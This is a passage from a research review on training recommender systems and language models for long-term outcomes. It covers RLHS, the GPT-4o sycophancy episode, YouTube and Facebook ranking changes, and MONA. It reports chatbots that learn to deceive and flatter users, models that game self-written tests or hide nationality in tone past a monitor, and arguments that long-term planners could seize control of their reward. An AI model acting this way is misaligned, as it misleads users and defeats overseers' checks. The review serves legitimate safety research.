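Researchers are now trying to repair rubrics as well as graders. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes randomly leaving out some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice, and proposes fixing a rubric's defects before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that changing the rubric during training and adding criteria that penalise faults can both help. Leaving criteria out should make each one harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. Penalties address the imbalance more directly, but only for faults that someone has thought to include.

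### Judging an answer after its consequences

All the judgements so far were made as soon as an answer appeared. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead had raters judge advice after seeing what it led to. They used a language model to simulate the consequences, because real ones would be slow to collect and sometimes harmful.

The main setting is an online shop where a chatbot can see a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer can't. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, asks the chatbot questions and then buys something or leaves. In training, a language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. It judged them either at the end of the chat (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the product it had bought met the requirement (hindsight).

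The researchers also scored how well the customer had really done. Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who spends $1,800 when a $900 television would have been suitable gets 0.5.

Training on immediate feedback raised the average satisfaction rating to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered the true result to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. This severe over-optimisation occurred with only 10,000 comparisons and a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Training on hindsight feedback produced a satisfaction rating of only 0.41 but a true result of 0.18.

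Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, half using each version. The participants asked questions and received answers prepared in advance. They gave one rating before learning whether their purchase was suitable and another afterwards.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
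| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference. This is the clearest experimental result in favour of a longer horizon, and unlike most of the work on reward models, it includes real people and a true goal that isn't judged by a model. Training on hindsight feedback also improved honesty a little outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training on hindsight feedback.

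Hindsight changed what the raters knew, and a longer wait would not have helped if it had given them no new information. The simulated future contains one decisive fact, whether the product has the feature, and the shop's table already contained it. A rater who could check the chatbot's claims against the table during the chat might have given equally good feedback. The true result also largely measures what raters learned in hindsight, so the proxy and the goal were unusually close.

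Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be accurate. If the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even when the simulator makes mistakes. They tested this by using the small chatbot's underlying model as the simulator, and the true result fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But in a shop the simulator has little to predict, whereas the consequences of medical or career advice are uncertain and take years to appear. For such advice, the training objective would itself be a prediction, with the same risks as a surrogate index that a company trains on.

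A theorem in the paper limits how much the simulation can miss by looking only N steps ahead. If people give each later step a fraction γ of the weight of the one before, the simulation misses at most a share γ^(N+1) of the possible range of value. With γ = 0.9, a fifty-step simulation misses at most about 0.5%. With γ = 0.99, it could miss up to about 60%, so a moderately longer horizon could still miss most of what matters to people who care about the distant future. The theorem assumes that the outcomes shown are correct. Longer horizons also carry risks when a system can plan, so a training method called MONA shortens them.

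#### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the immediate approval of simulated users. The models learned to win approval by manipulating and deceiving users, and could target those on whom this worked while behaving well towards the rest. An average over all users, or a test on a few typical ones, could easily miss this behaviour. OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users in its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

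Hindsight should help with only some of this behaviour. A shopper finds out that the television isn't 8K, but someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may never connect the result with the advice, or may still believe the decision was right, and would then give the same high rating a year later. Asking other people, such as the user's family or a wider range of raters, might catch problems that the user misses even in hindsight.

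## Case reports from companies that changed their objectives

In three well-documented cases, a company broadened the objective of a product with hundreds of millions of users. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and surveys, Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions", and OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Most accounts compare the product before and after the change, without a control group, but there were also a few randomised tests, which deserve more trust.

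### YouTube: from clicks to predicted satisfaction

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted views, and a click was enough to count as a view. Cristos Goodrow, writing for YouTube in 2021, gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video that promises footage of the match, finds someone in a bedroom talking about it, and tries another. Each such click counted in the video's favour, even though the fan had not found the highlights.

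In March 2012 YouTube began favouring videos that increased viewing time. It said that year that it counted time spent on the suggested video and on the videos people watched after it. This replaced the objective and extended its horizon from one click to the rest of a visit. Views fell by almost 20% in a day, Goodrow told Businessworld, but watch time rose and most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear.

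The rise in watch time is weak evidence that viewers were better off, because YouTube had just started optimising for it. The decline of misleading thumbnails is stronger evidence, although Goodrow gives no figure for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2021 post as evidence of a long-term increase in retention, but the post reports only the drop in views.

Watch time also had faults. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube now also measures "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five in a survey. Few people answer, so a model predicts everyone else's ratings, and engineers check its predictions against some real answers they hold back. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommendation system had focused on satisfaction since 2016, using surveys, shares, likes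 and dislikes.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube combined these signals. One model predicted both "engagement", such as clicks and viewing time, and "satisfaction", such as likes, dismissals and ratings. The system then multiplied the predictions together, using weights that engineers had tuned by hand. Liking a video is also a way of engaging with it, so the paper's satisfaction category partly measures engagement.

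In a live test, a new design for the model raised viewing time by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%. The old and new designs both predicted engagement and satisfaction, so the test didn't measure the effect of adding satisfaction to the objective.

#### A randomised test of adding satisfaction

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2025) compared two versions of a recommendation system on a large platform they don't name. They trained one on engagement alone. For the other, they multiplied engagement by the predicted probability that the user would give the item four or five stars, and set the reward to zero if that probability was below 75%. If engagement were counted in minutes, ten minutes on a video with a 90% chance of a good rating would earn nine points, and ten minutes on one with a 70% chance would earn none.

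The test ran for over a month on randomly assigned traffic. Five-star answers rose 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell 1.89%. Likes rose 0.53% and dismissals fell 3.03%, although the satisfaction model used neither. This is good evidence that adding survey answers to an objective can improve the satisfaction users report. The effects are small, perhaps partly because the researchers changed only one of several systems that supply candidate items, and a separate model chose the final list.

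When the researchers multiplied engagement by predicted satisfaction without the 75% cut-off, unsatisfying engagement fell but satisfying engagement didn't significantly rise. Only about 2% of people responded to the survey, and most responses were favourable, possibly because people prefer to rate things they enjoyed. The satisfaction model worked best when the researchers corrected for this by counting bad ratings three to five times as much as good ones in training.

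In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that YouTube's main reward is similar to the satisfaction measure in an earlier version of that research. Their system is designed to increase satisfaction both on the current page and in the user's later activity, while keeping other objectives above set minimums. Its first version raised the satisfaction measure by 0.21% compared with YouTube's previous system, and a later refinement added 0.66%. The tests lasted only weeks, so "long-term" in the measure's name refers to what the system is meant to predict rather than to the length of the tests.

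The system scores each video by how much future satisfaction it adds compared with the viewer leaving the page without clicking. Leaving has some value because the viewer may soon return through the home page. When the researchers treated that value as zero, satisfaction from the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, so a team that measured only its own page would have launched the worse version.

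Having several objectives also made YouTube's system less stable. When the objectives' weights were fixed, one change to the model's design moved a secondary objective by 13%, although such changes are not supposed to affect the balance between objectives. YouTube now recalculates the weights during training, and the same change moved that objective by 1.5%.

#### What a satisfaction survey leaves out

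Goodrow acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore has human evaluators rate videos for accuracy and potential harm. It trains a model on their judgements and lowers the ranking of "borderline" videos. After it began doing this in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The demotion worked as intended, but this figure doesn't measure whether viewers became better informed.

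YouTube has kept its older objectives and added new ones. According to Search Engine Journal, clicks and watch time remained important in 2025, alongside surveys. None of these accounts includes the weights on each objective, so an outsider can't tell how often predicted satisfaction overrides predicted viewing time. Nearly all the evidence comes from YouTube or Google employees, who mostly describe changes that the company kept.

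### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product managers would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interaction, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported another motive found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

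Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, according to a company document described by KVIA, an American television station. Facebook used these answers to help set the weights for different relationships, but the resulting metric counted only what people did.

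Facebook broadened its objective, but only by adding other measures of engagement. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment, a message or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, four substantial comments earned more points than a hundred likes, and an argument earned as many as a friendly conversation.

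#### Warnings from publishers and staff

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed post about things that white people are "guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that Facebook's approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", and found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

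Political parties changed what they posted after Facebook changed its algorithm. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, which makes it less likely that the parties were just blaming Facebook for a tone they would have adopted anyway.

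#### What the holdouts measured

In Facebook's tests in August 2018, time spent fell as expected, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Cunningham and colleagues list results about how users felt, taken from leaked documents. In one 2018 holdout test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being between users with the recent ranking changes and those who had gone without them for six months.

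That result is disappointing for a change that Zuckerberg had presented as good for well-being, and it may be too favourable. When the Polish party became more negative, people in the holdout could see its posts too, so the comparison would miss that harm. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had declined. Those surveys could detect harm to everyone, but they couldn't show that the new metric had caused it.

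#### Removing some of the weights

Facebook's formula also rewarded a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this reward for political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Staff proposed extending it to other posts. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if it lowered the company's meaningful social interactions metric by much. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for being likely to draw comments or shares.

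Facebook took years to remove the weight on the "angry" emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that from 2017 Facebook counted each of its five new reactions as five likes. It cut this to four likes in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight on "angry" to zero, a year after its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts.

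After the last change, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall. This suggests the company could have removed the weight on "angry" earlier without losing much activity. But in the same round of changes, Facebook also raised the weights on "love" and "sad" and stopped counting one-character comments, so the improvement may not have come entirely from the change to "angry".

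Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singled out anger when the extra weight applied to every new emoji. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, which at five points each comes to about 2 billion points for anger and 55 billion for love. The formula therefore didn't favour anger overall, but it could still give a large boost to a post that mainly made people angry.

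Facebook also had trouble making the quality terms in its ranking formula effective. It could halve the score of a post that its models classified as harmful. The average score was a few hundred, so this was usually enough to push the post far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. A company can therefore add an objective to its formula without affecting the posts that rank highest.

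Most of this evidence comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to Congress and that journalists later obtained. They are more candid than a company blog post, but they are only a selection. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin for the news site Gizmodo, published 37 of the files and left out two parts of a series explaining the metric because they contained sensitive information. Leaks intended to expose harm probably overrepresent failures, just as YouTube's own accounts overrepresent successes. The contrast between the two companies is therefore weak evidence that surveys work better than comments, although Christakopoulou and colleagues' experiment separately supports surveys.

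### OpenAI: training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Before April 2025, OpenAI already trained GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, on a mix of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says these signals cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the company's published rules for how its models should behave. An update completed on 25 April added a reward based on the thumbs data and changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

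The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points. If one change cuts the main signal's weight to 70%, the flattering answer still loses by 0.1 points. If a second change cuts it to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points. Testing either change alone would have revealed no problem.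 OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, but YouTube's unstable objectives show that engineers can shift a balance unintentionally.

#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

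That test was poorly suited to finding this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The model had just been trained to earn thumbs-ups, so getting more of them was weak evidence that its answers had improved. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments had the same weakness when the judge was related to the proxy. People who enjoy flattery would probably also prefer the flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison and might use ChatGPT more.

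Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The company watched early use for two days after the launch. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick reversal limited exposure, so the case provides no evidence about the long-term effects of such a model.

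#### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could judge them only from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and explain each update's known limitations. These measures broaden the evidence OpenAI considers before a launch, but they don't address whether or how later models should train on the thumbs reward.

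OpenAI was unusually frank for a company, particularly in admitting that it launched the update despite its testers' doubts. But it published its account only a week after the launch and called its explanation an early assessment. The account includes no measure of how much more sycophantic the model became, and no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct test of the explanation. OpenAI says that users' memory settings may have made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

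OpenAI says it measured patterns of use in the A/B test, but does not list them among the rewards it trained on. The case is therefore evidence about training a chatbot for immediate approval, not about training one to keep people talking. The company's explanation about approval is plausible because Williams and colleagues had already produced manipulative behaviour by training models on the approval of simulated users, without changing memory or adding fresher data.

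## Simulations and experiments on systems that pursue long-term goals

OpenAI says that rewarding immediate approval helped make GPT-4o flatter people. Rewarding systems for how people are doing months later is an obvious remedy, but a system can then gain by changing the people it serves or by securing its own position, neither of which benefits a system rewarded only for its next action.

Suppose a recommendation system makes two recommendations to the same person. If it shows what the person already likes, it earns 1 each time. If it first shows something that shifts the person's taste towards more gripping content, it earns 0 and then 3. A system that maximizes only the immediate reward shows what the person already likes, while one that maximizes the total shifts the person's taste, because it earns 3 instead of 2. If the second reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, the totals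 are 1 + γ and 3γ, so the system shifts the person's taste once γ exceeds 0.5. The rewards would be the same whether the new taste was good or bad for the person.

### Making users easier to serve

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether a short-sighted learner ignores the second option.

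In one test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1, so constant cooperation yields more reward in the long run. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should defect, and ordinary short-sighted learners nearly always did.

The researchers then trained a group of these learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although each still trained only on its current reward. Those that happened to cooperate scored well over time, and the selection step copied them. Larger groups and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common. Q-learning, a standard short-sighted method, failed in three of five runs even without selection. It mostly repeated its last move, so its records mixed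 up the benefit of having cooperated before with the effect of cooperating now.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing an article raised a user's interest in similar ones, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. With selection, the system learned faster to predict clicks, and users' interests drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, selection caused more drift only once the system was right more than 60% of the time. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so it can show how selection increases drift but not how often real services cause it.

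The proposed remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that if one learner gives up immediate reward for a later gain, a different learner receives that gain. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

#### Penalising changes of taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues gave simulated recommenders an explicitly long-term objective. The simulated users gradually adopt tastes that the feed serves well. Users with certain tastes also make more predictable choices, so a system gets more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

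Besides engagement, the researchers calculated how much people would have valued the chosen items if they had kept their original tastes, and if they had the "natural" tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They trained the penalised systems on all three scores, weighted equally.

| System | Engagement | Value under original tastes | Value under "natural" tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
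| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

When engagement was the only objective, lengthening the horizon raised engagement by 31% and cut the total by 35%. With the two extra objectives, the same change raised the total by 24%. In this simulation, a longer horizon amplified whatever the objective contained, and helped only after the designers had added the missing objectives. Some of the 24% gain is circular, because the penalised systems trained on the total.

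The penalty also cut the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, leaving it below that of the ordinary short-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company might not accept it.

A real company can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and forecast how they would change. When they used this model to train and assess the systems, it ranked them correctly but greatly underestimated the harm. It estimated a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised long-horizon system, when the true figure was 3.36, but its estimate for the penalised system was nearly right.

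Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real tastes may change differently. Their penalty also discourages welcome changes, because it applies to any move away from a person's original tastes, whether they have come to love opera or to watch gambling. Even the short-horizon system changed tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon system, though less strongly.

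### MONA: planning only as far as an overseer approves

A system that pursues long-term goals may earn a high reward through a series of actions that each look harmless, but that its designers would reject if they understood the whole plan. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method for preventing it, developed at Google DeepMind, doesn't require anyone to detect it.

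Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to the earlier actions that led to them. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", doesn't. It trains the system to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model, and makes the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

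In the two-step example, showing what the person likes earns 1 now plus approval of 1 for the next recommendation. Shifting the person's taste earns 0 now plus whatever value the overseer places on the new taste. If the new taste is for watching gamblers and the overseer sees no value in that, the shift earns nothing, so the system leaves the person's taste alone. But the system will shift the person's taste toward opera if the overseer values that taste at 3. It can therefore carry out long plans, provided the overseer recognizes the value of each step.

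#### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues first had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve programming problems in two steps. The model wrote ten tests for a problem and earned a small reward if another model judged them valid and correct, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. It then wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed those tests.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA version earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both versions used the same reward function, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code also affected how the model wrote its tests.

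The second task was to accept or reject invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model wrote a summary, which another model checked for mentions of nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers designed the applications so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

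MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary version scored higher, but its results fell sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. The summary for a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent included the phrase "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant included a warning that she had very little disposable income.

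The model did hide nationality in its tone, but it is less certain that it learned to do this to evade the monitor. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may have had little to do with the hidden code.

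The last test was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both in and collect two rewards. Agents with longer horizons did this more often. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the published results of a neural network version, in which ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. With MONA, the agent never cheated and performed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When training started from an agent that always cheated, MONA removed the cheating.

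#### What MONA costs

In the two language-model tasks, MONA gave up only reward that the designers didn't want the system to earn. But they worry that MONA could also keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. None of the three tests contained such a strategy, so they couldn't measure this loss.

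How much performance an agent loses by using a short horizon depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals an expert's expected future reward after each action, the system does at least as well as the expert. In the grid, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably when approval was noisier. Lengthening the horizon only partway can also make an agent do worse. In a problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it follows a path that starts well and ends badly.

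MONA doesn't address faults within a single step, such as flattering the user or writing code that simply lists the expected answers. It also removes the gain from multi-step tricks, but the system could still stumble on one. In early 2025, its designers advised against using it on the systems of the time because they were weak enough for developers to notice and correct most cheating.

Heath replaced the grid's perfect overseer with one trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely succeeds has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is poor evidence of safety. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once.

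### The case against building long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, Science, 2024) considers systems that plan far better than people. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a goal better over a long horizon. If people can withhold such an agent's reward, the agent can expect more reward by removing their control.

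An agent's planning horizon matters because taking control requires effort now and brings benefits later. If taking control reduced reward by 100 units at first and then added one unit a day, only an agent that looked more than 100 days ahead would have reason to do it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise says that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never invests in new capabilities that would benefit it only after those steps.

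Cohen set out the assumptions in an interview with Jakub Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do, act rationally under uncertainty, and be able to experiment with how its reward reaches it without losing much. It must also consider it possible that interfering with the reward would benefit it, and a takeover must be possible. Once it controlled its own reward, the agent could gain more only by making interruption less likely, and Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

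Testing would not establish whether a long-term planning agent is safe. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous, and an agent that recognises a fake chance can behave well during the test. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning sufficiently capable long-term planners and controlling the resources needed to build them. According to the 2024 press release *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems*, they did not think any system existing at the time was dangerous in this way.

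Cohen's alternative is an agent that works with one person in a sealed room. Its task and rewards end before the door opens, so it gains nothing from affecting the world outside. He concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

#### Objections

In *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Baron replies that Cohen and colleagues misdescribe reinforcement learning. A reward makes the behaviour that preceded it more likely, but the system needn't value rewards or look for them, just as a person can have a habit without wanting the thing that formed it.

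This is a good objection to part of the argument. In the loan experiment, training made biased summaries more common because they led to higher scores, which shows that a system can cause some long-horizon harm without valuing reward. But training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs during training, and a system can't practise taking over the world's infrastructure. Cohen's scenario requires a system to foresee the benefit of something it has never done, which none of the experiments described here tests.

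Thorstad (2026), a philosopher, disputes the more general claim that capable agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems for this claim establish a version strong enough to imply an existential threat. A forum post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, offers a reason to expect a weaker version. A system that finishes long tasks has to keep working towards an outcome despite obstacles, and from the outside that looks much like wanting it. This is a reason to expect persistence at a task, which does not by itself imply seizing power.

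*Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. A regulator could presumably observe these sequences more easily than an agent's planning horizon.

#### Recent evidence from language models

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, 2026) found no steady increase in signs of power-seeking during reinforcement learning. Alparslan tested successive versions of OLMo-3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, for behaviour such as deception, acquiring resources and resisting oversight. The rate of such behaviour was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% after about 200 steps and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a preliminary test of a larger version, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

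These results are evidence against a simple upward trend. A developer who tested at step 200 would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who tested at the end. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of time horizons, because the training rewarded answers that a program could check rather than outcomes months away. The models that graded the behaviour also agreed with one another only moderately.

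Researchers are also trying to improve long-horizon training. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use hindsight to work out which actions in a long task contributed to its result, a connection that MONA deliberately removes. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which studies explicit planning in language-model agents, warns that better planning could help agents exploit weaknesses in a reward model, but does not measure this effect. Direct comparisons of short and long horizons still come mostly from small, artificial tasks.

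### Judging the long term without planning for it

A company can still take long-term results into account. It can train a system on its next action, run a holdout for a year, and let people decide from the results whether to keep the system. If users' tastes have changed, reviewers can ask why before they count the extra viewing as a success, and the system never receives a reward for the change.

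This separation is much weaker when the reward is a long-term prediction. Suppose the company in the two-step example uses past data to predict the total engagement that follows each kind of recommendation, and the prediction is 2 for the item the person likes and 3 for the item that shifts their taste. A system that maximises this score one step at a time will shift the person's taste, just as a long-term planner would.

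Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if approval equals the best future reward any policy could obtain, a one-step system behaves exactly like a perfect long-term planner. They present the proof as evidence that MONA need not sacrifice performance. But the proof also implies that if the underlying reward is flawed, the one-step system will exploit the flaw as fully as the planner would.

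In the loan task, approval came from the loan decision of a fixed copy of the model instead of an overseer's judgment of each summary. The system being trained soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, which swayed the fixed copy's decisions. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not how well it scored.

A more accurate forecaster doesn't necessarily help and, as with label bias, makes the problem worse if it predicts the wrong outcome. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who relies on a prediction market to judge the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high score and bid up the price, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

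The Spotify and Pinterest systems train on signs of later listening and saving, so they are closer to outcome-based approval than to MONA. They choose only podcasts or images, which leaves little room for elaborate plans, but they could shift someone's taste without one. Pinterest's system is rewarded for drawing users into new interests. Many users may welcome this, but their later activity can't show whether they do. Hindsight feedback raises a similar concern, and Farquhar and colleagues expect an overseer's foresight to be safer than hindsight for systems far more capable than people.

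Even human judgement can bring the long-term incentive back if it selects among enough versions. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version retains the most users after six months does slowly what Krueger and colleagues' selection step did, and some of the winning version's advantage may come from changing its users. If retention varies randomly between versions along a bell curve, the better of two will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above it. Reviewing two candidates a year therefore applies little selection pressure, while automatically tuning hundreds of variants comes much closer to training on the long-term result.

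Reviewers could reduce this pressure by also asking how much people would have liked the items they now choose before their tastes changed. Carroll and colleagues' simulation suggests that this measure can identify manipulative systems, but reviewers would still have to decide which changes in taste people are glad of.

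## Studies that widen whose judgements count

When reviewers decide which changes in taste users welcome, they are judging on behalf of people who may disagree with the reviewers and with one another. Thomas and Uminsky propose involving the people affected. Those people might supply data, such as ratings of a chatbot's answers. They might also help set the weights between objectives, for instance by deciding how much viewers' satisfaction should count against the accuracy of what they watch. Most studies recruit more people to supply data but leave the weights to researchers or the company.

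### Why more answers can't set the weights

Suppose a video service asks its users whether its ranking should mainly reward viewing time, satisfaction or accuracy, and learns exactly what each of them thinks.

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Viewing time | Satisfaction | Accuracy |
| 35% | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Viewing time |
| 25% | Satisfaction | Accuracy | Viewing time |

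The service should reward viewing time if the option with the most first choices wins. If the service instead drops satisfaction, which has the fewest first choices, and holds a run-off between the other two, accuracy beats viewing time by 60% to 40%. If it compares the options in pairs, satisfaction wins, because 60% of users prefer it to viewing time and 65% prefer it to accuracy.

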